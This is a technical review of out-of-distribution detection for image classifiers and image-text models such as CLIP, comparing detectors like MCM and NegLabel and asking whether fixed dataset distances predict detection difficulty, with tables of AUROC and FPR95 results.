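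The benefit depends on the ID data. These are average AUROCs over the same four OOD sets, iNaturalist, Textures and two collections of scenes:

| ID data | Best cosine alone | MCM |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford-Pet (cat and dog breeds) | 99.95% | 99.62% |
| Food-101 | 99.28% | 99.43% |
| ImageNet-20 (20 classes) | 97.71% | 99.32% |
| ImageNet-1K | 83.59% | 90.77% |

The best cosine alone is the image-text distance with its sign reversed, so the second column is also evidence about the dataset distance. With a thousand classes, almost any image resembles some name a little, and the distances of ID and OOD images overlap more. On ImageNet-1K, the overlap was greatest for Textures, which is far under every version of the near and far labels. Its AUROC was 71.68%, against 85.95% to 89.31% for the other three sets. Subtracting each image's average cosine over the classes before computing the dataset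 distance would make roughly the same correction as MCM.

It is less clear that text prototypes are better than image prototypes. Ming and colleagues compared MCM with Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet-1K, using the same CLIP image encoder, and got an average AUROC of 90.77% for MCM and 73.14% for Mahalanobis distance. But Ren and colleagues had found that plain Mahalanobis distance does badly on CLIP embeddings without fine-tuning, so it is a weak baseline. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* reports 90.97% for a nearest-neighbour detector that uses ID images and 90.82% for MCM on the same four OOD sets.

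Another experiment tested whether class names help the detector ignore backgrounds. The ID images showed birds, and the OOD images had the same backgrounds but other objects, such as a boat on water. MCM had an AUROC of 98.36%, compared with 90.99% for a classifier fine-tuned on the bird images. Mahalanobis distance, which uses no text, reached 99.55%, so the high scores seem to come more from CLIP's image encoder than from the class names.

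MCM also does poorly at detecting new classes that resemble the old ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* reports that its AUROC for ImageNet-1K in the OpenOOD benchmark is 60.11% on the near sets, compared with 84.77% on the far sets. This is disappointing because, under the argument from meaning, the benefit should have been largest in cases like the wolf and the husky.

### Names for everything else

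MCM compares an image only with the known classes. If "fern" isn't one of them, a picture of a fern is still matched to the closest class, even if the match is poor. Negative-label methods add names that are not ID classes. Li and colleagues describe several ways to find these names. ZOC generates candidate names for each test image, while EOE asks a language model for categories that look like the ID classes, for example three that resemble a horse. CLIPN instead trains prompts with the meaning "no" for each class.

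NegLabel, a widely used method from 2024, takes its negative words from WordNet, a large lexical database. It selects words whose text embeddings have low cosines with the ID names. The score is the share of the total that goes to the ID names:

score = Σ over ID names of exp(s/τ) / Σ over ID names and negative words of exp(s/τ)

This turns an absolute distance into a comparison between the known names and all the others. It raised the average AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 90.82% for MCM to 94.21%. FPR95 fell from 32.20% to 1.91% on iNaturalist, but only from 46.20% to 35.59% on the scenes of Places. WordNet contains many names of plants and animals, so the negative words may come close to naming the iNaturalist images. A dataset distance based on negative words would have the same bias, and an OOD set could look far away only because the dictionary covers it well.

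The score also depends on the number of negative words. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.28 with its correct name, and 2,000 negative words each have a cosine of 0.22. With τ = 0.01, each negative word gets 0.25% of the weight of the correct name. Together, the negative words get about five times the weight of the correct name, so the score drops to 0.17.

*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, published in 2026, objects to how NegLabel chooses its words. Training pushed matching images and texts together, but never directly compared two texts with each other. A word can therefore be far from every ID name and still be close to the ID images. In one example, the negative word "Amauropelta" scored higher than the correct name for a picture of a triceratops. The proposed remedy, InterNeg, chooses words by their distance to images:

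1. It averages the embeddings of 16 ID images per class to get an image prototype.
2. It measures the distance between each class name and its own image prototype.
3. It keeps a candidate word only if the word is farther from every image prototype than that class's own name is.
4. It ranks the remaining words by how much farther they are, summed over the classes, and keeps the top 2,000.

The objection is sound, but this change improved AUROC by only 0.35 points, from 94.21% to 94.56%. Most of InterNeg's improvement to its final 97.43% comes from a second step, which turns test images that look clearly OOD into additional negative text embeddings. With that step and NegLabel's original word choice, AUROC was 97.11%. The second step is unsuitable for a dataset distance because an image's score would depend on which images came before it.

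The objection matters more for the shortcut of comparing the names of OOD classes with the names of ID classes and skipping the images, because that distance relies entirely on comparisons between texts.

*Beyond Raw Similarity* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2026) argues that raw CLIP similarity is often too high for OOD images, and that negative prompts add settings that may not carry over to other datasets. Its detector uses a frozen copy of CLIP and a copy adapted to a few ID images, and adds up the four cosines between each copy's image embedding and each copy's text embedding. An OOD image that fools the adapted copy must also match the frozen one to get a high score. For example, if adaptation has turned an image's embedding by 60°, the score can't exceed 3.46 out of 4.

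### Separating content from style

All of these methods give an image a single number that mixes changes in content and style. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried to measure the two separately. They compare deciding what counts as OOD to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains one can remove from a heap before it stops being a heap. Existing test sets label an "African bush elephant" as OOD even though "African elephant" is an ID class, and an athlete in a T-shirt as OOD even though "T-shirt" is an ID class. They propose measuring how far an image has shifted instead of deciding whether it is OOD.

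Labels for style are scarce in large image collections, but anyone can write sentences that change only the content or only the style. Long and colleagues combined ImageNet-21K class names with CLIP's prompts to make groups of three texts, such as:

- "a photo of a dog", the standard text
- "a sketch of a dog", with a different style
- "a photo of a truck", with different content.

They then learned a square matrix W that multiplies each CLIP embedding. The first half of the resulting vector is the semantic part and the second half is the covariate part. For the semantic parts, training minimizes

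distance(standard, different style) − distance(standard, different content) + α

where α is a fixed margin. This pulls the photo and the sketch of the dog together and pushes the truck away. For the covariate parts, the two distances swap places, so the photos of the dog and the truck move together and the sketch moves away. A further penalty keeps W close to orthogonal, meaning that it only rotates or reflects the space. The rotation loses no information, and the inner product of two embeddings is the sum of the inner products of their two parts.

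Long and colleagues trained W on texts alone and applied it to images, relying on CLIP's alignment between the two, which they acknowledge is imperfect. As a check, they classified ImageNet-1K test images by comparing each part of an image's embedding with the same part of the class names' embeddings. The full embeddings gave an accuracy of 70.11%, the semantic parts 67.49% and the covariate parts 7.31%. On ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes in other styles such as drawings, the semantic parts were more accurate than the full embeddings, at 66.81% against 64.82%. The split works, but the covariate parts' accuracy is still about 73 times that of random guessing among a thousand classes, so they retain some content.

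To measure an image's shift, they take the distance from its semantic part to the tenth-nearest semantic part among the ImageNet-1K images. Using the tenth instead of the nearest reduces the influence of stray images. They do the same with the covariate parts. They then divide each distance into eight levels to form an 8 × 8 grid, and sort 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images into it. They use text in defining the grid's axes, but the final distances are between images, a comparison that *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* describes as inconsistent with CLIP's training.

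### Eight detectors on the grid

Long and colleagues tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet-1K. They computed the AUROC for each cell of the grid with enough images, then averaged over the covariate levels to get one value per semantic level. The table below shows the correlation between this average and the semantic level number. It also shows the change in AUROC points from level 1 to level 8, calculated as the published slope per level multiplied by seven.

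| Detector | Correlation with semantic level | Change with content | Change with style | Change with style, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP (highest softmax probability) | 0.97 | +39 | −14 | +2 |
| ODIN (softmax with temperature and altered input) | 0.97 | +37 | −3 | +5 |
| ASH (removes most activations) | 0.98 | +39 | −12 | +5 |
| DICE (keeps the most important weights) | 0.97 | +32 | −9 | −1 |
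| KNN (nearest neighbours) | 0.98 | +46 | −15 | +12 |
| MDS (Mahalanobis distance) | 0.98 | +25 | −14 | +20 |
| GradNorm (size of gradients) | 0.91 | +9 | −4 | −5 |
| RankFeat (removes the dominant feature component) | 0.78 | +6 | +6 | −7 |

For most of the detectors, a larger difference in content makes an image much easier to detect. This is the best evidence that the gap is a difference in meaning. GradNorm and RankFeat are exceptions, with gains of only 9 and 6 points. Long and colleagues suspect that these two respond to low-level features that CLIP doesn't capture.

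The last column comes from a second test with generated images. Long and colleagues considered the styles in ImageNet-21K too limited, so they used an image generator with 51 style templates, such as film noir and papercut, to make 5,000 images for each of the 64 cells. On these images, a stronger style shift made detection easier for five of the eight detectors. Their explanation is that a mild change of style obscures the content, while an extreme change itself looks unfamiliar. For MDS, style had a larger effect than content, which had an effect of 19 points here.

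The generated images are a weaker test than the real ones. Their levels are based on the distance between the prompt and the ImageNet-1K images, so they reflect what the generator was asked to draw. Generators also leave their own patterns in images, and Long and colleagues suspect that classifiers detect them. This could explain why most detectors did better on the lowest semantic levels of the generated set than on those of the real set.

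### How much the correlations prove

Almost any steady rise over eight levels gives a high correlation, which makes the value of 0.98 less impressive. The logarithms of the numbers 1 to 8, for example, have a correlation of 0.96 with the numbers themselves, even though the curve flattens noticeably. The correlation also does not measure the size of the effect. GradNorm reaches 0.91 with a gain of 9 points.

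Averaging also hides the variation within each level. Suppose the average detector score rises by a tenth of a standard deviation per level. The correlation between score and level is then only 0.22 across individual images, but nearly 1 across the eight level averages if each level has 100,000 images. A benchmark set such as iNaturalist contains images from many levels, so these results don't show how well the measure would rank whole OOD sets.

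Content and style are also strongly related in real images. The counts that Long and colleagues publish imply that the average covariate level rises from 1.6 at the lowest semantic level to 5.0 at the highest. Among the million images with the smallest semantic shift, only nine are at covariate level 7 and none at level 8. They left out cells with too few images, so the lowest semantic level lacks the strongest style shifts and the highest covariate levels lack the smallest content shifts. Strong style shifts and small content shifts both make detection harder for nearly all the detectors on real images. Including the missing cells would therefore have lowered the averages at both of those ends and probably made the effects of content and style larger. The main finding about content still holds, but the claim that style hardly matters is less secure, because the measured drop for MSP is already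 14 points and the true one is likely larger.

Part of the improvement in detection as content shift grows may also come from more accurate labels. The lowest semantic level contains the elephants and T-shirts that motivated the study, and a detector that accepts such an image is arguably correct. MSP had an AUROC of 68.0% on ImageNet-21K as a whole and 79.5% on the subsets with larger semantic shifts, where these labelling problems are rarer.

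The shift measure also resembles KNN, one of the detectors it is used to evaluate. KNN scores an image by its distance to a nearby training image in the ResNet-50's embedding space, and the shift measure uses a distance to a nearby ID image in CLIP's. KNN shows the largest gain, as one would expect if the resemblance mattered. But the resemblance can't fully explain the gains, because MSP and ASH use no distances and still gain 39 points.

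Long and colleagues regard high sensitivity to content as the mark of a good detector. This standard is questionable because a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 100% at every level, and so a sensitivity of zero.

### Meaning relative to the training labels

The grid uses the same semantic axis for every classifier. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, a 2024 preprint revised in 2026, Long and colleagues argue that the training labels determine what counts as semantic. The background of an image is irrelevant to an object classifier, for example, but semantic for a scene classifier.

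Long and colleagues define two spaces using the centers of the ID classes, μ_1 to μ_k. The semantic difference space is the set of all directions that can be built from the differences between these centers, so it has at most k − 1 dimensions. The covariate space is everything perpendicular to it. Suppose two classes are centered at (−5, 0) and (5, 0), which makes the semantic difference space the horizontal direction. An OOD set centered at (5, 20) is 20 units from the nearest class center, so it is far away by a class-aware distance. But vertical position doesn't help separate the two classes. They prove that if each class is a Gaussian with the same round shape, a linear classifier's vertical weights vanish once training has converged. The classifier then gives the OOD set the same outputs as the class centered at (5, 0).

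They extend the result to nonlinear networks under restrictive conditions and call this extension conceptual. Their experiments test the idea on real images, changing the training labels but not the test images. One uses 100 dog breeds from ImageNet, either as separate classes or merged into a single "dog" class alongside 99 classes of other objects. The others use DomainNet, a collection of images of objects in six styles, with either the objects or the styles as classes.

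| Images to detect | Training labels | AUROC of MSP |
|---|---|---|
| New dog breeds | 99 objects and "dog" | 51.4% |
| New dog breeds | 100 breeds | 74.0% |
| New objects | 5 styles | 51.4% |
| New objects | 300 objects | 75.1% |
| New style (clip art) | 300 objects | 53.0% |
| New style (clip art) | 5 styles | 84.5% |

In the dog experiment, both classifiers were tested on the same known and new breeds. A distance between these two sets of test images that ignores labels is the same for both classifiers, yet detection rises from chance with one to 74% with the other. An image-text distance can change between them, because replacing "dog" with a hundred breed names changes the prototypes, but Long and colleagues did not test whether it changes by the right amount.

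The theory fits the clip art result well but does not fit every new style. Quick line drawings were easy to detect as out-of-distribution even for a classifier trained on objects, with an AUROC of 80.4%. That classifier recognized the object in only 14.5% of the drawings, while the separate object classifier in the clip art experiment recognized it in 61.7% of the clip art. A style that degrades the features used for recognition also shifts the image within the semantic difference space, so the division between content and style depends on what the network learned.

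Long and colleagues also propose a way to audit benchmarks. They freeze the classifier, train a linear probe on its embeddings to separate ID from OOD images, and report the probe's AUROC. The probe reached 98.7% on ImageNet-C, which contains blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged photographs of known classes. These images would have been much harder to separate from the ID images if the network had discarded everything outside the semantic difference space, so it had clearly kept a great deal of information about image quality.

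The probe's AUROC is somewhat related to difficulty, but unlike a detector, the probe trains on OOD images. With SSB-hard as the OOD set, the probe reached 96.8%, while the best of ten detectors reached 77.2%. With NINCO, the probe's AUROC was slightly lower, at 93.6%, but the best detector's was higher, at 85.2%. The embeddings contain enough information to separate SSB-hard almost completely from the ID data, but the detectors fail to use it.

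## The view that difficulty depends on the classifier and the detector

The dog-breed experiment by Long and colleagues showed that changing the training labels can change detection difficulty even when the images stay the same. Sceptics conclude that a pair of datasets has a detection difficulty only for a particular classifier and detector. Their theoretical argument starts with a limit that holds for every detector.

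### A ceiling on AUROC

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Let δ be the total variation distance between the distributions of a detector's scores on ID and OOD images. Accepting an image is an event, so at any threshold the share of ID images accepted exceeds the share of OOD images accepted by at most δ.

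Write x for the share of OOD images accepted. The share of ID images accepted is then at most x + δ, and never more than 1. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the ID share against the OOD share. It can't exceed the area under the line x + δ up to x = 1 − δ, where the line reaches 1, plus a rectangle of width δ and height 1:

AUROC ≤ (1 − δ)²/2 + δ(1 − δ) + δ = 1/2 + δ − δ²/2

With δ = 0.5, no detector exceeds an AUROC of 87.5%. FPR95 has a matching floor of 95% − δ, which is 45% here.

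Even δ doesn't fully determine how well an ideal detector would do. When δ is 0.5, a detector reaches the ceiling if half the ID images and half the OOD images get scores that never occur in the other group, while the remaining halves have identical score distributions. If instead half of an OOD set looks exactly like ID data and the other half looks nothing like it, δ is still 0.5, but the best possible AUROC is only 75%.

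The same upper bound holds for detectors that use a network's features, with δ measured between the ID and OOD features. An encoder can't raise δ, because it gives identical images identical embeddings, but it can lower δ by giving different images the same embedding. On raw pixels, δ is practically 1 for both wolves and digits, so the upper bound is 100% for both. Wolves must therefore be harder to detect because the encoder lowers δ or because the detector falls short of the bound, which casts doubt on the idea that a pair of datasets has a fixed difficulty.

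### What a detector can learn from ID data alone

The ceiling applies to a detector designed with full knowledge of both distributions, whereas real detectors are built from ID data alone. In the earlier example, the ID data have a standard deviation of 2 and the OOD set has the same mean and a standard deviation of 1, so δ is about 0.32 and the ceiling is 77%. Someone who knew both distributions would flag the inputs nearest the mean and get an AUROC of 70%. A detector that flags the inputs farthest from the mean gets 30%, and nothing in the ID data indicates that it should do the opposite.

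Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) study when OOD detection can be learned from ID samples alone in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. The learner is given the set of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions, but not told which pair is the actual one. It must find a rule whose error is close to the lowest achievable. They call the problem uniformly learnable if one sample size is enough for every possible pair, and non-uniformly learnable if the necessary size may vary from pair to pair.

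When the two distributions overlap, no rule can avoid all errors. The learner may still get close to the lowest achievable error, so overlap does not always make the problem unlearnable.

More surprisingly, Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no learner succeeds on every pair of non-overlapping ID and OOD distributions, even if the sample size may vary. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many ID distributions, so a region without training images could belong to the ID data or to the OOD data.

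The problem becomes learnable if every ID point is more than some known distance τ from every OOD point. The learner can then use a nearest-neighbour detector that accepts everything within τ of a training point. If the ID data also fit within a region of limited diameter, one sample size is enough for every pair of ID and OOD distributions. The problem is also learnable without the gap if one of the two distributions has a sufficiently smooth density.

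The result for a gap of τ gives some theoretical support for measuring distance, but τ is the distance between the closest points of the two distributions, while the Fréchet distance and the mean distance to the nearest class describe whole sets. A single OOD image almost identical to an ID image brings τ close to zero but barely changes the other two measures. The proofs also cover the worst case among all allowed distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks are better behaved than the worst case.

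### One pair of datasets, many results

A standard hard pair uses CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution (ID) data and CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution (OOD) data. In 2021, the best published AUROC on it was about 85%. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) fine-tuned networks on CIFAR-100 after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a much larger image collection. They tested both Mahalanobis distance and the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

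| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 (convolutional) | 87.01% | 81.71% | 81.15% |
| BiT R101x3 (convolutional, larger) | 91.55% | 90.10% | 83.69% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained without labels | 88.95% | 88.78% | 81.25% |
| Vision transformer | 90.95% | 95.53% | 91.89% |
| Convolutional network and transformer combined | 91.71% | 96.23% | 92.08% |

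Detection performance does rise from 85% to above 96%, but only the combined network passes 96%. Classification accuracy doesn't explain the differences between networks, since the larger BiT network classifies better than the plain transformer but detects worse. The amount of pretraining data doesn't explain them either, because the BiT networks and the transformers pretrained with labels all used ImageNet-21k.

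Because δ limits the highest possible AUROC, an observed AUROC also gives a minimum for δ. Apart from sampling error, an AUROC of 96.23% is possible only if δ between the combined network's ID and OOD features is at least 0.73. The smaller BiT network's AUROC of 81.71% requires a δ of only 0.40, but its ID and OOD features may differ more than this, and Mahalanobis distance may not have captured the full difference.

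ImageNet-21k also contains dogs, birds and ships, so the network had already been trained on classes much like those in CIFAR-10, even though they were new to the final classifier. This complicates a comparison of architectures, but it fits the sceptics' argument, because a distance between CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 doesn't account for the network's earlier training.

Information about the OOD classes raises the result further. Fort and colleagues reached 98.7% by training on one image from each OOD class, and 99.46% with ten. They got 94.8% using CLIP and only the names of the OOD classes. They also tried the task themselves and scored about 96%.

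Outlier Exposure trains a classifier to be unsure about a large collection of auxiliary images. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* found the method nearly perfect on small benchmarks but disappointing at ImageNet scale, and attributed much of the early success to auxiliary images that resembled the OOD test images. For such a classifier, difficulty may depend as much on the OOD set's distance from the auxiliary images as on its distance from the ID data.

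Some of the variation is due to chance. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) repeated the transformer experiment five times and got an average Mahalanobis AUROC of 91.13%, with a spread of 7.86 points. Its best run reached 95.23%, close to the original 95.53%. *Average of Pruning* (2023) found that AUROC can change sharply between neighbouring checkpoints late in a single training run, and that changing the scoring rule did not prevent this. A dataset distance is the same for all those runs and checkpoints, so it can't predict such changes. A difference of a few points between two networks also needs several runs to be convincing.

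### Fifty-six versions of one network

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 classifiers that shared the same ID data, ImageNet, but were trained in different ways. They used eight OOD sets in four categories: near, far, extreme (such as handwritten digits) and synthetic.

Krumpl and colleagues then divided the variation in AUROC among its sources. The category of the OOD set explained 34.22%, the largest share. The combination of classifier and detector explained another 21.05%, far more than either did alone, so a detector that is good on one classifier may be mediocre on another. When they left out the near sets, on which most detectors perform poorly, the combination's share rose to 33.4%.

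These percentages, which both sides can cite, depend on the OOD sets and training methods in the study. Adding an OOD set of blank images would probably increase the category's share, and adding more unusual training methods would increase the classifier's. The near and far categories also follow the ImageNet grouping that Zhang and colleagues based on detector performance, so 34.22% is a generous estimate of how much a distance could explain.

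The experiment also indicates that training matters because it changes the classifier's features. Some methods for improving accuracy train on blends of two images or paste part of one image into another. Krumpl and colleagues found that these methods compress the features and increase the overlap between ID and OOD data. ReAct, a detector that clips unusually large activations, works well with ordinary training but performs worse when a training method changes those activations. Mean AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, and declined slightly above that.

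Part of the difficulty comes from the ID images. Across the 56 classifiers, MSP had an average AUROC of 90.72% on ID images the classifier had labelled correctly and 67.70% on those it had labelled wrongly. The overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by the number of images in each group. If both figures stayed the same, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% would raise MSP's AUROC by 4.6 points without any change in the OOD set. GRAM, a detector that uses correlations between features throughout the network, had practically the same AUROC on both groups, so it would gain almost nothing.

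Even with the classifier fixed, which sets are harder can depend on the detector, as it did for MSP and ViM on the near and far sets for CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues report the same kind of difference between RankFeat and the energy score, which adds up the exponentials of all the logits. No single ordering of the near and far sets matches all of these detectors. GradNorm poses a similar problem for any distance based on meaning, because it barely responds to a change of content in the grid experiment by Long and colleagues.

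### Level, sharpness and corpus

Image-text models need no training on the ID classes, only their names, so one might expect results to be more stable. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested this with seven detectors, 17 ID datasets and three image-text models. Every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one ID dataset. They explain the failures by three kinds of evidence:

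- Level is the cosine between an image and its best-matching class name.
- Sharpness is how far that cosine exceeds the average over all the class names. Some detectors also use how much one region of the image stands out from the rest.
- Corpus is an outside collection of words, here WordNet, which helps only if it covers the difference between the ID and OOD images.

An image's level is the cosine of its best text match, which equals one minus the image-text distance. Its sharpness is how clearly that match stands out from the others. A dataset distance that averages the image-text distance therefore doesn't measure sharpness. MaxLogit uses the level, while MCM depends only on sharpness. Neither quantity can generally be calculated from the other. For example, cosines of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 have the same level as cosines of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.29, but the best match stands out much more clearly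 in the first set.

These are some of the FPR95 values with CLIP:

| ID data | MaxLogit (level) | MCM (sharpness) | Mahalanobis | NegLabel (corpus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 75% | 61% | 96% | 47% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 2% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 61% | 98% | 0% | 38% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65% | 83% | 39% | 89% |
| MNIST | 24% | 32% | 0% | 70% |

EuroSAT is almost impossible for MCM but trivial for Mahalanobis distance. MCM relies on how sharply an image matches one class name, and satellite images match none of theirs sharply. However, their embeddings form a compact group that is easy to tell apart from ordinary photographs. ImageNet-1K is easier than EuroSAT for MCM but far harder for Mahalanobis distance.

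NegLabel's results depend on its dictionary. Between 89.5% and 93.0% of the negative words it selected for other ID datasets were also selected for ImageNet. Those words suit ImageNet but do little to separate handwritten digits from other images.

The bird and satellite rows use a shared pool of OOD images. De la Jara and colleagues did not remove overlapping categories from this pool, so some images may show a known class. This affects the absolute values, but all the detectors in a row were tested on the same pool.

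Changing the image-text model also changes the results. The next table shows MCM's FPR95 for CIFAR-100 with CLIP, with Google's SigLIP2 and with Meta's PE-Core:

| OOD set | CLIP | SigLIP2 | PE-Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 55.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 93.3% | 88.1% | 63.4% |
| Textures | 92.0% | 94.1% | 31.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.7% | 87.3% | 52.2% |
| SVHN | 63.4% | 46.4% | 0.8% |
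| MNIST | 61.8% | 100.0% | 8.2% |

The house numbers in SVHN go from hard to detect to almost perfectly detectable when the classifier changes, even though the images, class names and detector formula stay the same. MNIST is the hardest set with SigLIP2, where the detector accepts every digit as in-distribution, and the second easiest with PE-Core. A fixed CLIP distance assigns each pair of training and shifted datasets one value, regardless of the classifier.

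FPR95 makes such differences look larger than AUROC does. If the ID and OOD scores were normally distributed with equal variance, FPR95 values of 63.4% and 0.8% would correspond to AUROCs of about 82% and 99.8%, which is still a considerable difference. Averaged over the six OOD sets, MCM's AUROC is 76.3% with CLIP, 78.8% with SigLIP2 and 91.5% with PE-Core.

De la Jara and colleagues propose a remedy that slightly weakens the sceptical case. It converts a detector's own score, the level and the sharpness to percentiles of the ID data and uses the lowest of the three, so an image passes only if it looks normal on all three. On their main benchmark with CLIP, this reduced the FPR95 gap between the best and worst of five detectors from 29.9 points to 3.3. Some of this convergence is automatic, because the modified detectors share two of their three components. But the result suggests that detectors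 disagree partly because each one leaves out available evidence.

The modified MCM's performance still depends on the model. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, its FPR95 is 41.4% with CLIP, 49.6% with SigLIP2 and 2.0% with PE-Core.

### Defining OOD by what the classifier gets wrong

If difficulty depends on the classifier, perhaps the definition of OOD should too, as Reinhardus Averly and Wei-Lun Chao proposed in 2023. Under their model-specific definition, a detector should accept the inputs that the deployed classifier would label correctly and reject the rest. It should always reject an image of a new class, since the classifier has no correct label for it. It should reject an image of a known class, such as a dog, only if the classifier would mislabel it, whether the image is blurry or clear.

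This matches what users of a classifier usually want, which is to avoid wrong answers whatever the cause. It also removes the need to decide whether fog changes an image's content or its appearance. However, a dataset distance then can't even determine which images are OOD, because the answer differs between two classifiers trained on the same data.

The definition also changes which detectors look good. In tests by Krumpl and colleagues, GRAM was among the best at detecting new classes, but its AUROC for separating correctly from wrongly classified ID images was 50.03%, about the same as guessing. MSP reached 84.75% on that task. A detector that does very well under the usual definition could therefore miss many of the errors that the model-specific definition includes.

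This view makes results hard to compare across classifiers. Suppose one classifier mislabels 400 of 1,000 foggy photographs of known classes and a better one mislabels 100 of them. The first classifier's detector should then reject at least 300 photographs that the second classifier's detector should accept. The better classifier could have a lower AUROC because only its most confusing errors are left. It would still be the safer system because it makes fewer errors to begin with.

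### The case for a fixed yardstick

Those who use fixed distances can accept nearly all of this evidence. They need a way to describe OOD sets that doesn't depend on the detectors being compared, and a fixed distance can provide this even if it doesn't equal difficulty.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier keep their CLIP-based groups fixed while changing the classifiers and detectors, so they can see how the best detector varies with distance and classifier. Among convolutional networks, they found that detectors based on the margin between classes do best on near sets, while detectors that use the geometry of the embeddings become more competitive as the distance grows. Different detectors lead on fine-tuned vision transformers. They argue that the best choice of detector depends on the classifier's geometry, so using a fixed distance doesn't require assuming that difficulty is fixed.

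A more ambitious reply is that OOD sets may keep the same order of difficulty even when their absolute difficulty changes, because encoders trained on similar images probably make similar errors. With ImageNet-1K as ID data, De la Jara and colleagues report MCM results on five OOD sets, and the order is the same in all three image-text models. From hardest to easiest, the sets are SSB-hard (FPR95 of 79.2% to 88.7%), NINCO, Textures, OpenImage-O and iNaturalist (28.0% to 31.9%). OpenImage-O and iNaturalist are nearly tied in two of the models, but the rest of the order is clear.

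*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) offers similar evidence from ordinary classifiers. It builds an OOD set from ImageNet-1K's own validation images and compares it with other sets on eight supervised models, using the best of 21 detectors in each case. The new set had the highest FPR95 for every model, by 7.1 to 18.2 points. One model's FPR95 averaged 21.2% on the other sets but was 65.0% on this one. A likely reason is that the images come from the same source as the ID data, so no classifier can rely on a difference in appearance.

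However, a stable order of difficulty can have causes other than distance. The same study cleaned 11 popular OOD sets, and average FPR95 fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. Every set improved, by between 0.7 and 25.1 points. Flaws in a dataset can therefore make it look hard for every classifier, whatever its distance from the training data.

The six OOD sets for CIFAR-100 make 15 pairs, and the same set is harder for CLIP, SigLIP2 and PE-Core in only seven of them. A fixed distance can match at most two of the three models on each of the other eight pairs, five of which include MNIST. The order that matches the majority on every pair, from hardest to easiest, is Places365, Tiny ImageNet, Textures, CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN. It is correct in 37 of the 45 comparisons, or 82%. For the five ImageNet sets, the best fixed order is correct in 100% of comparisons. These are the highest scores that any fixed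 distance could reach on MCM's results with these models, and an actual distance may rank the sets less well.

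## Do global or class-aware distances predict detection difficulty better?

Some fixed distances come closer to those limits than others. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compute two global and two class-aware distances on the same images with the same encoder, so the distances can be compared directly. The four often disagree, most clearly on the SVHN images of house numbers.

### Four distances for the same images

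The study covers four ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) and SuperCIFAR-100, which merges the CIFAR-100 classes into 20 broader ones. Each ID dataset is paired with eight OOD sets: SVHN, Places365, Textures, the scene dataset iSUN, cropped and resized versions of the scene dataset LSUN, and two of the other ID datasets.

These are the distances from CIFAR-10. The last two columns are averages over the images in each set.

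| Set | KID | FD | Distance to nearest centroid | Distance to nearest text prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images (ID) | 0.0000 | 0.0028 | 0.6349 | 0.7183 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0002 | 0.1592 | 0.8085 | 0.7885 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.0009 | 0.3233 | 0.9256 | 0.8060 |
| iSUN | 0.0015 | 0.4890 | 0.8393 | 0.7943 |
| LSUN, cropped | 0.0015 | 0.5129 | 0.8168 | 0.7797 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.0016 | 0.5248 | 0.8634 | 0.8045 |
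| Places365 | 0.0021 | 0.6379 | 1.1471 | 0.8337 |
| Textures | 0.0020 | 0.6698 | 1.0647 | 0.8231 |
| SVHN | 0.0020 | 0.7009 | 0.8607 | 0.7744 |

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier call the centroid distance angular in their main text but define it as 1 minus the cosine in an appendix. Only the angle fits the reported values. The average distance from the Places365 images to their nearest class centroid is 1.1471. If this were 1 minus the cosine, the average cosine would be −0.15, which is very unlikely given that Liang and colleagues measured an average of 0.47 between random photographs. As an angle in radians, 1.1471 is 66°, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.41. The ID test images are at 36°.

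SVHN is the farthest set from CIFAR-10 by FD, ahead of Textures and Places365. But it is closer than Tiny ImageNet by centroid distance (49° versus 53°), and it is the closest of all eight sets by text distance.

KID helps explain why FD is so large for SVHN. On these embeddings, KID is almost exactly 3/d times FD's first term, the squared distance between the means, so we can use it to split FD into its two terms. With d = 512, the first term is about 0.34 for SVHN and 0.36 for Places365, while the covariance term is about 0.36 for SVHN and 0.28 for Places365. SVHN's mean is therefore no farther from CIFAR-10's than Places365's is, but its covariance differs more. The same holds for d = 768. The covariance probably differs more because house numbers vary much less than photographs of animals and vehicles. The distance to the nearest centroid doesn't measure this difference.

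FD and the centroid distance conflict on iSUN as well as SVHN. With Tiny ImageNet as the ID data, iSUN is farther away than CIFAR-100 by FD (0.38 against 0.22) but closer by centroid distance (0.71 against 0.80).

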